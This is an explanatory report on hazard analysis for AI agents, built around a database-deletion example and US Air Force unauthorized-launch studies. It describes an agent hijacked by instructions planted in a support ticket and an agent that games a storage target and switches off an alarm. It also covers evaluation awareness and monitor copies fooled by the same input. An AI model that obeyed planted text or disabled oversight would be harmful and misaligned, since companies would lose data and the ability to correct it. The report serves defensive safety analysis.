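# Hazard analysis of unintended high-impact actions by AI agents

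## What counts as an unintended high-impact action, and what a hazard analysis asks

Hazard analysis is the part of safety engineering in which analysts work out in advance how a system could cause harm. Engineers have long used it on reactors, aircraft and weapons. Researchers and AI developers now apply it to AI agents, which are AI models that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as a shell (a text window for computer commands), a browser or a company's software. An agent with access to real systems can delete records, attack another system or change critical code when nobody in charge wanted it to. The analyst lists the ways this could happen and identifies which ones need a response.

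Suppose a company runs a coding agent that has credentials for its production database, the live database that holds customers' orders, and for its release pipeline, which automatically tests new code and releases it to customers. An engineer asks the agent to remove unused data, and an hour later the company's order history is gone.

### Three routes to the same loss

The agent may have made an error. Suppose it searched for tables that no program had read in ninety days, and the results included the order history, which only the accountants open, and only at year's end. Nobody wanted that table deleted, and an agent with better information would not have deleted it.

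Another possibility is that an outsider hijacked the agent. While checking which tables were still in use, the agent read a customer's support ticket containing an instruction for any AI agent to clear the order history as part of the clean-up. NIST, the U.S. government's standards institute, uses the term "agent hijacking" for attacks in which someone plants malicious instructions in data that an agent may read, and the agent acts on them. In this case the attacker intended the loss but had no authority over the database.

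The remaining possibility is that the agent was pursuing a goal its operators never set. Suppose its training had rewarded low storage bills. It deleted live records because that was the quickest way to lower the bill, then used its pipeline credentials to switch off the alarm that would have alerted an engineer. No outsider had tampered with the agent. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) likewise separates attacks on a model from cases in which an uncompromised model games its specification (meets the letter of a target but defeats its purpose) or otherwise pursues misaligned objectives.

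In all of these cases, "unintended" means not intended by the people with authority over the system, meaning the company and the engineer acting for it. An error is an inadvertent action, which no one intended. Hijacking and the pursuit of a foreign end produce unauthorized actions, because a person or the system itself aimed at the result without permission. The analyst doesn't need to settle whether a language model can intend anything in the full sense. A more practical test is what the agent does when someone blocks its first attempt. An agent acting in error should stop once someone tells it that the accountants need the table, while one with an end of its own may look for another way to reach it.

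In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) sort harms in much the same way, by which actor, if any, has bad intent. A harm is misuse if the user has bad intent, misalignment if the AI system does, and a mistake if nobody does. They also include structural risks, which arise among many parties with no single one at fault. They sort harms this way because the defences differ. Testing, staged rollout and automatic checks on each action work against mistakes. Against misalignment, Shah and colleagues would treat the model as an untrusted insider, with access controls and monitoring.

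Their definitions fit the database case imperfectly. They define misuse as a user giving the harmful instruction, but when an agent is hijacked, the instruction arrives with the data and the user is innocent. They define misalignment as the system "knowingly" causing harm against the developer's intent, and they use "knowingly" broadly enough to cover a learned bias that works like an instinct and a model whose training has taught it that a harmful action is good. On that reading, the agent with the storage bills counts as misaligned even if nothing inside it resembles a plan. They also set mistakes aside, because they argue that ordinary safety practice already makes severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely and should work as well for AI. But by severe harm they mean significant harm to humanity, so their conclusion doesn't extend to a company that could lose its only database.

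In a chapter of *Nuclear Scholars Initiative* (2015), by Ahn, Davydov and colleagues, Elise Rowan distinguishes unauthorized and accidental nuclear launches from a miscalculated launch, in which everyone follows procedure but the order rests on false information. A similar borderline case arises when an agent wrongly reports that a database table is unused and a manager approves its deletion. Although the manager had the authority to approve the command, no one with authority wanted the loss. The deletion still counts as an unintended high-impact action because the approval was only as reliable as the agent's report.

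### Hazards, scenarios and ground rules

An action is high-impact if its harm is severe or if it is hard to reverse before it does damage. Reversibility often depends on things far from the agent, such as how backups are stored. Deleting a company's order history is disastrous if the backups share a storage volume with the original, but only a nuisance if a fresh copy sits behind a separate password. PocketOS, a small software firm, kept its backups on the same volume as its data and lost both to a single call from a coding agent in April 2026, according to its founder's account in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* and Kamel (2026), *Claude-Powered AI Coding Tool Wipes Entire Company Database In Nine Seconds*. NIST asked developers and security researchers how far anyone can yet undo an agent's unwanted actions in practice.

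The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) defines a hazard as a state of the system that will lead to a loss under worst-case surrounding conditions. (STPA, System-Theoretic Process Analysis, is a method for finding hazards in the commands and feedback between the parts of a system.) In the example, the loss is the disappearance of the customers' records, and the hazard is that the agent can erase them, backups included, without anyone else's consent. The hazard exists before anything goes wrong, and a careless query or a malicious ticket could then lead to the loss. This definition directs attention to what the company controls, since it can revoke a credential but can't stop strangers from writing tickets.

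A scenario, or pathway, is a specific chain of events from a starting condition to a loss. For example, an outsider plants the text, the agent reads it and issues the command, the database accepts the command, and nobody steps in.

Ground rules are the assumptions that analysts fix before they start, about where the system ends, what the agent has permission to do, and which safeguards work. In Thomas (2020), the first step of STPA includes defining the system's boundary and identifying losses and hazards. These choices strongly affect what the analysis finds. For example, analysts who assume that backups can always be restored will find no deletion scenario that ends in a lasting loss, even if they would find many for the same agent and database without that assumption.

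*Risk Assessment*, by Haugen and Rausand, distinguishes the worst-case scenario, the gravest one that is physically possible however unlikely, from the worst credible scenario, the gravest one that is "plausible or reasonably believable". In the stricter sense, a scenario is credible if it fits the ground rules and a designated judge has found it realistic enough to require a response. When someone other than the system's builder formally makes that decision, it is a credibility certification. The U.S. Air Force has its own definition of a credible scenario for nuclear weapons, in the instruction *Unauthorized Launch, Threat Mitigation, and Launch Action Studies* (2019).

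### Risk as a set of triplets

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, gave the definition that risk analysts such as Paté-Cornell (2025) still cite. A risk analysis, they wrote, answers three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Each scenario sᵢ therefore comes with a likelihood pᵢ and a consequence xᵢ, and the risk is the whole set:

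R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

For the company the set might look like this, with invented numbers.

| Scenario | Likelihood per year | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| The agent misjudges which data is unused | 2% | $1 million |
| An outsider hijacks the agent through a ticket | 0.5% | $5 million |
| The agent chases a storage target and disables the alarm | 0.1% | $20 million |

Kaplan and Garrick kept likelihood and consequence separate because multiplying them, a common shortcut, can give very different risks the same value. In the table, the top and bottom rows both come to $20,000 a year, although one is an annoyance the company will probably survive and the other might put it out of business. Kaplan and Garrick instead added up the likelihoods from the most damaging scenario downward, which gives the chance of a loss of at least a certain size. For a loss of $5 million or more, that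 chance is 0.5% plus 0.1%, or 0.6%.

If the analyst had never thought of hijacking, the calculated chance of losing $5 million or more would be 0.1%, a sixth of the earlier figure, even though the database would be the same. Omitting a scenario gives the same result as assigning it a probability of zero, but without anyone having argued that it carries no risk.

Critics of the *Reactor Safety Study*, the U.S. nuclear regulator's 1975 assessment of power-plant accidents, had argued that nobody should trust its results because the list of possible scenarios is infinite and any analysis is finite. Kaplan and Garrick agreed that the list is always incomplete but rejected the conclusion, because the same is true for every alternative, including not building the reactor. Similarly, if the company takes the agent's credentials away, it must give them to a person, and nobody can list every way a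 person might lose a database. Kaplan and Garrick also proposed adding a row, number N+1, for "other" scenarios, which TU Delft's *Probabilistic Risk Analysis*, a current textbook, describes as common practice. Nothing in that row has happened yet, since any scenario that had would be listed in its own row. Analysts can use that record and Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, to estimate how likely such scenarios are.

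The record for AI agents is short. An accident that happens once in ten years on average has about a nine in ten chance of not happening in any given year, and a company that changes models every few months hardly accumulates even one year of comparable experience. The extra row also gives an engineer nothing to fix. Kaplan and Garrick's example was turbine trips, which involve no adversary, whereas an outsider who wants the order history will look for the pathway that the defenders missed. Rowan, in the volume by Ahn and colleagues, reports that the U.S. National Academies advised against relying on probabilistic risk assessment to improve security at nuclear weapons sites, because the likelihood of an attack is so hard to quantify.

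### Too short a list, and too long

Listing more scenarios to avoid omissions also fails, because the list becomes too long to use. An agent with thirty permitted commands can run 810,000 different four-command sequences. Most are harmless, but no team could read them all to find the ones that aren't. Even a few hundred plausible scenarios would leave a small security team unsure which to address first. If the team requires human approval for everything on the list, the engineer will eventually approve requests without reading them, including the one involving the order history.

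It helps to group similar scenarios. Kaplan and Garrick pointed out that each row is a category, so "pipe break" covers breaks of every size. In the same way, "the agent deletes data still in use" can cover thousands of command sequences. But a category that is too broad hides important differences. If the company puts the erring agent and the hijacked agent in one row, it may spend its whole budget on better labels for its tables, which would do nothing about the ticket. A sensible rule is to split a category wherever the defence would differ, which is the reason Shah and colleagues gave for their divisions.

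Under a deadline, analysts will tend to leave scenarios out rather than list too many, because a long list takes up their time immediately, while an omission causes no trouble until a loss occurs.

### A scale of severity

Severity is one way to decide which scenarios deserve attention. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) offer a scale for "loss of control", which usually means that people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. They worried that without agreed grades, people would raise alarms over small failures and make others sceptical about large ones. They drew 40 loss-of-control scenarios from 130 works and kept the 12 that were concrete enough for a dollar estimate. They graded these by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to stop both the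 system and the harm it has started).

Deviation, the lowest grade, covers harm that people can contain easily and at little cost. Its upper limit is about $1.4 billion. This is the inflation-adjusted value of the $1 billion threshold that a 2011 U.S. government assessment used to count a cyberattack on data as a national-level event. The next grade, bounded loss of control, covers great damage that is difficult and perhaps very expensive to contain, but still possible to contain. Eight of the twelve scenarios fall here. The other four, which all end in human extinction, are strict loss of control, the grade in which the loss is total and permanent.

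The lost order history is a Deviation on this scale. Stix and colleagues give the same grade to a real case in which a coding system wiped a production database despite explicit instructions to change nothing, and they do not regard such events as loss of control proper. That cut-off is reasonable for a government planning for national emergencies but would be a poor one for the company. A loss far below $1.4 billion could bankrupt it, so "high-impact" has to include losses well below the top of the Deviation grade.

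The scale is also less precise than its graph makes it look. Stix and colleagues used economic cost to measure both severity and persistence, and entered the same estimate for each, so the scale can't separately show a harm that costs little but that nobody can stop. Their least costly scenario comes to about $30 billion, roughly twenty times the threshold, so they have no examples just above it. They acknowledge that small deviations may be "canaries in the coal mine", and the database case is an example. A broad credential, no second approval and backups on the same volume would allow the same chain of events at a hospital group or a power company, with a far worse loss.

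### What can make a scenario credible

The severity of a scenario does not establish whether it could happen, and different steps in the same scenario can need quite different evidence. In the hijacking scenario, the system's design determines whether text from a ticket reaches the agent, whether the credential permits deletion, and whether the backups would be deleted too. An engineer following an established procedure such as STPA can answer these questions from diagrams and access lists. A desk study does similar work for a hypothetical deployment, but its findings hold only as far as its ground rules do.

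Experiments can test whether the agent would obey the planted text. A test can establish technical feasibility, meaning that the step can happen at all. With enough runs, it can also measure propensity, meaning how readily a model takes a harmful action that it is able to take. But a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it, a problem known as evaluation awareness. It is harder to test completion without intervention, meaning whether the agent could finish before someone noticed and stopped it, because this depends on the company's alarms and staff as much as on the model.

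Experts can estimate likelihoods that tests can't measure. Kaplan and Garrick treated a probability as a measure of a state of knowledge, so an expert's estimate deserves as much trust as the knowledge behind it. Developers' risk reports can draw on internal logs and tests that outsiders never see, but developers have a stake in the conclusions, so outside reviews of those reports matter as separate evidence.

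An incident demonstrates the whole chain at once, but only for one agent with one set of permissions, and only after the loss. A company may survive learning this way that an agent can destroy its order history, but Shah and colleagues argue that nobody should wait for the most serious harms to appear. They call this an evidence dilemma, because work on defences has to start before there is clear evidence that AI systems have the capabilities behind the risk.

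## How the US Air Force studies unauthorized nuclear launch

Nobody has ever launched a nuclear weapon without authorization, and Rowan, in the volume by Ahn and colleagues, knew of no close calls. The U.S. Air Force must still decide which possible ways of causing an unauthorized launch deserve money and attention. Its procedure for doing so is in Air Force Instruction 91-106, which it published in 2019 and certified as current in April 2023.

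That document describes the steps and the committees but leaves the ground rules and rating scales to a separate guide, which isn't public. An older edition, the U.S. Air Force's *Unauthorized Launch and Launch Action Studies* (1993), includes both. It covers only ground-launched missiles, while the current edition also covers aircraft that carry nuclear weapons. The scales may have changed since 1993, but the older versions are still the best public evidence of how the ratings work. In both editions, "agent" means a human attacker, not an AI system.

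### Deliberate and accidental launches

The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon System Safety Assessments* (1996), a chapter of its safety manual, describes one analysis for unauthorized launches and another for inadvertent launches. An unauthorized launch is the deliberate launch or release (except jettisoning) of a nuclear missile or bomb before anyone has executed an emergency war order. An inadvertent launch is accidental or unintentional.

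Analysts study inadvertent launches by looking for component failures, human errors and combinations of the two, usually with fault trees (diagrams that trace an accident back to its possible causes) or estimated probabilities. They study unauthorized launches by looking for ways a person could bypass the safeguards. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014), which replaced the 1996 manual, treats the two analyses separately.

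A company could run both analyses on its database agent before an incident, without having to predict whether the cause would be an error, a hijacking or a foreign goal.

The Department of Defense requires every nuclear weapon system to meet four standards of surety, which covers safety, security and control. A weapon in an accident must not produce a nuclear explosion. Nobody may deliberately arm or launch a weapon without orders, and no weapon may be armed or launched inadvertently. The fourth standard, as stated in *DoD Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2013), required only "adequate security".

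In December 2024 the Department of Defense replaced that directive with an instruction, DoDI 3150.02, *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024). The security standard now requires the department to prevent unauthorized access or actions, "by physical or digital means", that could lead to the loss of a weapon or to its unauthorized arming, launch or release. The wording of the other standards did not change. In the department's press release, *DOD Reissues Nuclear Weapons Systems Surety Program Standards*, Deborah Rosenblum, a senior acquisition official, said that the standards had not changed in substance since 1960.

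The Department of Defense glossary defines "digital means" as any method of logical access to computer and control systems, including their hardware and software. That definition would cover an attack by malicious code as well as one by a person at a keyboard. But the same glossary defines unauthorized access as close physical proximity to a weapon, so the standard may cover a remote intruder only through the words "unauthorized actions". The change does not by itself alter the Air Force procedure, because existing service rules stay in force until each service reissues its own. A standards catalogue lists the 2019 U.S. Air Force instruction as the most current.

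### From the launch path to a list of attacks

Analysts begin with the launch activation path, a model of a launch from the actions that authorize it to the flow of energy and information that carries it out. A single study may need many such models. They show which components take part in authorization and launch, and analysts treat those as the likely targets.

For each item on the path, analysts then prepare a life cycle flow, a model of the phases that the equipment passes through. The flow helps them identify where and when an attack is likely. For example, an attacker might find it easier to alter a part in a depot than at a guarded launch site. In 1993 the U.S. Air Force told analysts to treat the operational unit as the primary target but also to examine transport, contractors' plants and supply facilities.

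Analysts conduct a launch action study for each vulnerable component. They work out how someone could tamper with the component to help cause a launch, ignoring any protections outside it. The smallest unit of the analysis is the launch action basic event, which the U.S. Air Force defines as a unique attack on a specific component that contributes to an unauthorized launch. Analysts do not divide scenarios further because this is the lowest level at which they can assess technical feasibility and completion without intervention. A full scenario combines these events into a complete path to a launch.

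### How analysts rate a scenario

Under the 1993 scales, analysts rate each step High, Medium, Low or Unlikely for both technical feasibility and completion without intervention. Feasibility depends on whether the technology exists and how much testing the attacker would need. A step that needs no system-level testing rates High, and one that relies on unproved technology rates Unlikely. Completion without intervention depends mainly on detection and time. A step rates High if the attacker can finish it without challenge, Medium if, for example, he must get past unmanned security features, and Low if he must get past people or needs longer than the security force takes to respond. It rates Unlikely if intervention is certain.

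Neither rating includes the chance that anyone will attempt an attack. The U.S. Air Force told analysts to assume that if a technology exists, an attacker has the knowledge and ability to use it. This avoids having to estimate the likelihood of an attack, which the National Academies found so hard to do. A high rating therefore means that an attack would be easy, but not necessarily that it is probable. The Air Force described the ranking as a way to find the scenarios "most likely to occur", which blurs this difference.

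A scenario starts with the rating of its hardest step. If step i has feasibility fᵢ and a completion rating cᵢ, the preliminary rating of a scenario with n steps is

rating = min(f₁, …, fₙ, c₁, …, cₙ)

The length of the chain does not affect this result. Suppose each Medium step had a 50% chance of success. Ten independent Medium steps would all succeed about once in a thousand tries, yet the ten-step scenario is rated Medium, the same as a one-step scenario. The rule therefore overstates the likelihood of long chains, which is the cautious direction for a safety analysis. It is less cautious if an attacker can retry a hard step until it works, because the scales do not explicitly account for repeated attempts.

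The steering committee that oversees the study can correct some of this by hand. It may adjust a rating for factors that are hard to quantify, and it ranks scenarios that share a rating, considering their consequences, the number and independence of their steps, and how well the safeguards work. The Air Force called this ranking "subjective".

The hijacking scenario from the database example can show how the rating works. The Air Force has never rated such a case, and the ratings below are invented.

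| Step | Technical feasibility | Completion with no safeguard | Completion if a second person must approve deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider plants text in a ticket | High | High | High |
| The agent reads the text and obeys it | Medium | High | High |
| The agent deletes the order history | High | High | Low |
| The backups disappear with it | High | High | High |
| Lowest rating in the column | Medium | High | Low |

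With no safeguard, the scenario rates Medium because the agent may not obey. The second approval lowers the rating to Low. If the company instead installs a ticket filter that lowers the completion rating of the first step from High to Medium, the scenario stays at Medium. Under this rule, a safeguard lowers the scenario's rating only if it pushes some step below the existing minimum. Several moderate safeguards on different steps can therefore leave the rating unchanged even if together they would stop many attacks, which is a good reason to let a committee adjust the result.

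The U.S. Air Force now makes such comparisons in a threat mitigation program. For each possible safeguard, analysts estimate the money and staff it would require and adjust the feasibility and completion ratings of the scenarios it affects. They then rank those scenarios again and produce a prioritized list of safeguards. The Air Force says that removing a threat entirely is "rarely feasible or economically reasonable", so program managers usually choose by weighing costs against benefits. The Air Force also requires a check that a new safeguard doesn't weaken surety elsewhere.

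The comparison needs a baseline without safeguards. The 1993 ground rules provided one by requiring analysts to disregard procedural safeguards, including two-person control, at first and to consider them only later as mitigation. Otherwise, analysts could not have seen how much depended on two-person control.

### What makes a scenario credible

The U.S. Air Force considers a scenario credible only if it fits the assumptions and ground rules and a federal agency responsible for policy on that type of vulnerability has determined that it is credible. The definition gives the National Security Agency (NSA) as an example, which judges scenarios that involve code components.

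Haugen and Rausand described what a credible scenario is like, whereas the Air Force definition specifies only who decides whether a scenario is credible. It contains no probability threshold or list of required evidence. One practical advantage is that the agency that knows most about codes settles any dispute over whether a code could leak. But without stated criteria, outsiders cannot tell whether the agency decided well.

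The ground rules matter just as much, because a scenario that breaks one doesn't count as credible, however realistic it is. The 1993 rules allowed only one "cognizant" attacker per scenario, along with any number of third parties, so the study excluded plots between two cognizant insiders. Analysts also had to assume that delivered hardware and software had no manufacturing defects that could help cause a launch. Nobody outside the program can check whether these assumptions still hold. The 2019 definition refers to ground rules "in this instruction", but the instruction contains none.

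A working group of technical experts carries out or oversees the study. It reports to the Unauthorized Launch Senior Steering Committee, which includes members from the Air Force, the Navy, the Joint Staff, the NSA and the Energy Department's nuclear security agency. The committee helps set the baseline of technology and threats, adjusts scenarios for factors the working group missed, and approves credible scenarios and the requirements for mitigating them.

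It is unclear which scenarios the committee approves. Under the 2019 text, it approves scenarios when a formal safety study is "necessary, such as minor modifications and special briefings". The 1993 edition, which gave this power to the Air Force's nuclear safety office, had "unnecessary" instead of "necessary". The 2019 examples fit "unnecessary" better, so the change may be a mistake. If it is, the committee approves only scenarios that don't go to a formal safety study.

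A different body, the Nuclear Weapon System Surety Group, with members from several agencies, reviews the launch studies, evaluates ways to mitigate credible scenarios and proposes safety rules. An under secretary of defense approves the rules, according to the 2024 Department of Defense instruction. A rule in a separate U.S. Air Force instruction requires at least two authorized people at any operation with a nuclear weapon unless a specific rule allows otherwise. They must be able to detect incorrect or unauthorized procedures in the task.

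Under the 2014 Department of Defense manual, members of the surety group who disagree with its findings sign a minority opinion, which goes into the report in the same format as the majority's findings. If the military service disagrees with the group about whether a weapon meets the standards, it must give its reasons in the executive summary, so a senior official who reads only that summary will learn of the dispute.

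These bodies are only partly separate. The Air Force Safety Center's weapons safety office chairs the surety group and co-chairs the steering committee. The other co-chair is the program manager responsible for buying or modifying the weapon, who has a clear interest in the review finding few problems.

### Who may do the study, and who may read it

The U.S. Air Force bars a system's prime contractor, subcontractors and suppliers from working on the unauthorized launch study, even as consultants. In 1993 it barred only the contractor developing the system. It also withholds earlier studies from companies bidding to do the study, although the winner may ask to see them.

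The contractor developing the system can still influence the main study, because it may carry out the launch action studies that the main study starts from. This makes practical sense, since the contractor knows the components best and the analysis has to begin no later than the preliminary design review. But the independent analysts may never learn of a weakness that the contractor misses or plays down.

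Anyone who has had access to one of these studies, whether military, civilian or contractor, may never again serve on a two-person team that controls, operates or maintains an assembled nuclear weapon system. Readers sign a letter accepting this before they see the study, and they may decline without prejudice. They may still supervise such a team if they don't act as one of its members. In 1993 the ban applied only to the system or component in the study, and a reader could request a waiver after a major modification.

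The Air Force explains the penalty only by the nature of the material, but the reason is probably that two-person control depends on each member being able to catch the other doing something wrong. A person who has read a ranked list of ways to beat the safeguards is harder to catch, so the Air Force keeps that knowledge away from the people who handle the weapons. The Department of Defense imposes a similar bar on anyone with access to Sigma 14, the Energy Department's category for information on how someone might deliberately detonate a weapon without authorization.

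### Rowan's criticism

Rowan, in the volume by Ahn and colleagues, criticizes U.S. nuclear risk assessment in general, much of it probabilistic, rather than the Air Force instruction. She begins with incomplete lists. The launch path gives the Air Force some protection against this problem. An analyst who never imagines a particular plot may still be studying the right component, because the plot has to affect that component to cause a launch. The path helps less against an unforeseen technique.

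Her objection about hidden correlations concerns failures that look independent but aren't. Suppose two locks each fail once in a hundred attempts. If the failures are independent, both locks fail together once in ten thousand attempts, but if one corrupt guard holds both keys, the true figure may be closer to one in a hundred. Redundant safety devices can also interact in ways that disable them all at once. The Air Force's lowest-step rule avoids this error because it involves no multiplication. The same problem can still arise when analysts credit safeguards, since two safeguards may depend on the same person. In the 1993 edition, the independence of steps was only one factor in a ranking that the Air Force called subjective.

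Rowan also argues that risk ratings are subjective and that the raters often have a stake in the result. The organizations that build, maintain and deploy U.S. nuclear weapons also assess them each year. She recommends red teams, groups of experts who challenge the assessors' assumptions, but doesn't expect them to solve the problem. The ban on suppliers addresses one source of bias, but the program manager still serves as chair.

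Her strongest objection is to how analysts estimate human error. She cites an engineer, Niles Welch, who put the chance of an operator's error at one in a million because the operator was well trained, but gave no supporting evidence. In 2007 Air Force crews mistakenly flew six nuclear-armed cruise missiles from North Dakota to Louisiana, and for over 36 hours the weapons were unguarded and unaccounted for. Well-trained people at both bases had broken procedure. An analyst who rates a step Low because guards stand in the way assumes that the guards will do their job, but the 2007 flight shows that several people can fail to do theirs in the same incident.

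Human judgment has also prevented disasters. Rowan cites cases in which officers declined to act on false warnings of attack, sometimes against protocol. The 1993 scales do not explicitly account for the protection provided by a person who stops because something seems wrong. If an assessment counts people only as sources of error, it might lead an organization to automate their roles and lose one of its better safeguards.

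Secrecy makes it hard to judge how well the studies work. Rowan found no public account of how the surety group uses the launch analyses or what standards it applies to them. The results aren't public either, and in 1993 the U.S. Air Force classified any compilation of scenarios covering several areas of vulnerability as Top Secret. The absence of unauthorized launches is weak evidence that the studies work, because good analysis, a lack of attempts or luck could each explain it. Rowan quotes a former Air Force chief of staff who thought the chance of an unauthorized missile launch was "as close to zero as anything I can imagine". She also notes that two former defense secretaries, Robert McNamara and William Perry, stressed the role of luck in the absence of nuclear use since 1945.

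### Applying the procedure to AI agents

Neither edition of the Air Force instruction mentions AI, and a first search found no published application of the procedure to AI agents. The comparison below is original and is supported only by the reasoning given here.

The procedure depends on a known, fixed launch path. Engineers designed the launch function and know its parts, so an analyst can trace it from end to end. An AI agent with a shell has no such path. It can write and run new programs, so its possible actions have no practical limit, and a harmful sequence may consist entirely of permitted commands. The kind of loss also varies. A missile study concerns the launch or release of a weapon, but an agent might delete a database, leak it, or break something that nobody had thought to protect.

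Part of the method still works if the analyst starts from the asset instead of the agent. The company can list everything that can erase its order history, such as the database's own commands, the storage controls, the backup system and every account that can reach them. That list is far shorter than a list of everything the agent might do, and it applies whether the agent is mistaken, hijacked or pursuing its own goal. At PocketOS, this analysis should have shown that one deletion could erase the backups along with the data. The company must still decide beforehand which assets to analyze, and the analysis does not protect any asset left off the list.

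The life cycle flow needs little change for AI models, which pass through training, adjustment for a particular use, deployment and replacement. An attacker could interfere at any of these stages. Keeping the study current would be harder than it is for the Air Force, which can write an addendum when it modifies a missile. A company that changes models every few months would need to redo the study almost continuously.

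Technical feasibility ratings for an AI agent can also go out of date without any change to the company's systems, because a new model may be able to carry out a step that its predecessor couldn't. If analysts adopt the 1993 assumption and treat the agent as able to use any existing technique, they will rate nearly every step High, and the ratings will no longer distinguish between scenarios. If they assume the agent can do only what it has done in tests, they will underrate any step that it can carry out but that the tests didn't reveal.

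The rating for completion without intervention, by contrast, is usually obvious. An agent can issue a deletion command in less than a second, and no engineer responds to an alarm that quickly. Almost every digital step would rate High unless an automatic control blocks it or a person must approve it first. This result is still useful because it suggests prioritizing approvals and recoverable backups over alarms.

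Rowan's point about correlation also applies to two-person control. A company might have a second copy of the model review the first copy's commands. If both copies read the same planted text, whatever fools one may well fool the other, so they could fail together far more often than two independent reviewers would. A different model, or a person who sees the command without the ticket, would be closer to what the Air Force means by a second team member.

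The rule on who may read a study is directly relevant when the agent itself is the adversary. A coding agent often has permission to search a company's internal documents. If those include a ranked list of ways to disable the alarms, the agent has access to both the list and the credentials, which is the combination the Air Force forbids. The company can move the file to where the agent can't read it, but it can't remove similar material from the public text that developers use to train their models.

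## Methods for listing scenarios, and how complete the lists are

The Air Force starts its list of attacks from the launch path. Analysts of other systems have to choose a starting point, and the main methods differ in that choice. An analyst can work backward from a loss to its causes, work forward from a fault to its effects, go through the design with a list of prompts, or start from a model of who controls what. Analysts using one starting point can easily miss a scenario that would be obvious from another.

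### Backward from a loss

Fault trees were developed for the Minuteman, a U.S. nuclear missile. Ericson (1999) credits H. Watson of Bell Labs, working with A. Mearns, with developing the technique for the Air Force's evaluation of the missile's launch control system, and dates its origin to 1961. Boeing's *WS-133B Fault Tree Analysis Program Plan*, a guide to the technique for the missile's contractors, traces it to a Bell safety study of September 1962.

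Analysts put one unwanted event at the top of a fault tree and ask what could directly cause it. If any one cause is enough, they join the causes with an OR gate. If several must occur together, they use an AND gate. They then repeat the process for each cause, working down the tree.

Boeing's sample tree for an inadvertent launch has three main branches. In the first, a fault starts the final launch sequence. In the second, random failures open the silo and ignite the first stage without that sequence. In the third, random failures have the same effect as the early steps of the sequence, and a fault then starts the sequence partway through. An analyst who studied the sequence and the random failures separately could easily overlook the third branch.

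Under Boeing's ground rules, contractors analyzed the system "as designed, properly connected and properly operated", and assumed that failures occur at random. They also made the cautious assumption that every part a fault had to pass through was working normally, although a second failure might have blocked the fault. The other assumptions leave out design flaws, misuse and deliberate attacks, which are not random. Seven contractors each analyzed the equipment they supplied. The Air Force now bans suppliers from conducting the main study of unauthorized launches.

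In a fault tree for the database example, the company permanently loses its order history only if both of these things happen:

- The live copy disappears because the agent deletes the storage volume by mistake (a), a hijacked agent deletes it (h), or a fire destroys it (f).
- The backups are useless because the nightly backup job stopped weeks ago and nobody noticed (j), or because the company has lost the key that decrypts them (k).

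If addition stands for OR and multiplication for AND, the loss T is

T = (a + h + f)(j + k) = aj + ak + hj + hk + fj + fk

Each of the six pairs is a minimal cut set, a combination of events that is just enough to cause the loss. No single event is enough. But suppose the company keeps its backups on the same volume as the live data, as PocketOS did. Events a, h and f now destroy the backups too, so they belong in both brackets:

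T = (a + h + f)(a + h + f + j + k) = a + h + f

The longer combinations drop off the list because one event is enough on its own. Three single events replace six pairs, although no part of the system has become less reliable.

### Forward from a failure

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) works in the opposite direction. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) describes the usual steps. Analysts divide the system into components, write down what each one is for, and list the ways it could fail, with the causes and effects of each failure. A row for the company's backup service might list the nightly copy stopping as the failure, an expired password as the cause, and the lack of a recent backup as the effect.

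Analysts then multiply scores for severity, probability and detectability to get a risk priority number, which ranges from 1 to 125 if each score ranges from 1 to 5. Usually, a high detectability score means that a failure is hard to detect, so hidden failures rank higher. Sulaman and colleagues describe the reverse scale, where 5 means that existing checks will very probably catch the failure. On that scale, a backup failure with severity 4 and probability 2 scores 40 if an alarm would reveal it at once but only 8 if nobody would notice, so an analyst would wrongly put the easily detected failure first.

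FMEA also considers only one cause at a time, a limitation that Sulaman and colleagues acknowledge. The expired password and the mistaken deletion would appear in separate rows, each describing something the company could survive.

Event trees show what happens after a given starting event. If an agent issues a command to delete the order history, the tree branches on whether a second person refuses approval, whether the database can undo the deletion, and whether a backup works. These three safeguards can each work or fail, which gives eight combinations. Once one works, the rest are not needed, so only four outcomes remain: the second person stops the deletion, the database reverses it, the company restores a backup, or the data is lost. An event tree shows how much depends on the last safeguard, and analysts can attach probabilities to its branches, but it does not help them find the starting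 event.

### Guide words and ordinary variation

In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team goes through a design and asks how each part could deviate from what its designers intended. According to Sulaman and colleagues, the team usually has a leader and five or six analysts from different disciplines. They use guide words such as "no", "more", "other than" and "early". For the deletion command, "more" could mean that the agent deletes more tables than the engineer asked for, and "other than" could mean that it deletes a table of the same name on the wrong server. The team then looks for the causes and consequences of each deviation.

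The guide words can prompt people who would otherwise run out of ideas. But a deviation is a departure from an intention, and the intention itself may be wrong. If a table counts as unused under the company's written rule when no program has read it in ninety days, deleting an order history that has gone unread that long follows the rule. A team that treats the rule as correct will find no deviation. This weakness is serious when analyzing agents, because people often give them loose instructions and leave them to work out the details.

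Analysts using the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) describe how work normally happens, as a set of functions, without assuming that something must go wrong. For each function, they record its input, output, preconditions, resources, timing and controls, then trace how variation in one function affects the others.

Suppose the database team shortens its usage log from a year to ninety days to save space, the accountants start their year-end work two weeks late, and a busy engineer approves the agent's deletions after a quick look. Each is an ordinary adjustment that would usually do no harm, but together they make the order history look unused and remove the careful review that might have caught the mistake. FRAM suits this kind of loss, but the analyst must know how people actually work, which written procedures often don't show.

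### STPA on the database agent

Some accidents happen although every component works as specified, so an analyst looking for a broken part would find none. Leveson and Thomas give the example of Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft that crashed on Mars. Its legs unfolded as planned, and the movement produced a signal in the landing sensors. The software registered the signal as a landing and shut down the engines 40 meters above the surface.

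STPA treats safety as a problem of control. A controller sends commands to a process and receives feedback from it. The controller chooses its commands using a process model, its picture of the current situation. Leveson and Thomas apply these terms to both software and people, and the terms also fit an AI agent.

The analysis begins with losses and the hazards that could lead to them. For the company these might be:

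- L-1: The company permanently loses records it needs.
- L-2: The company cannot take or fill orders.
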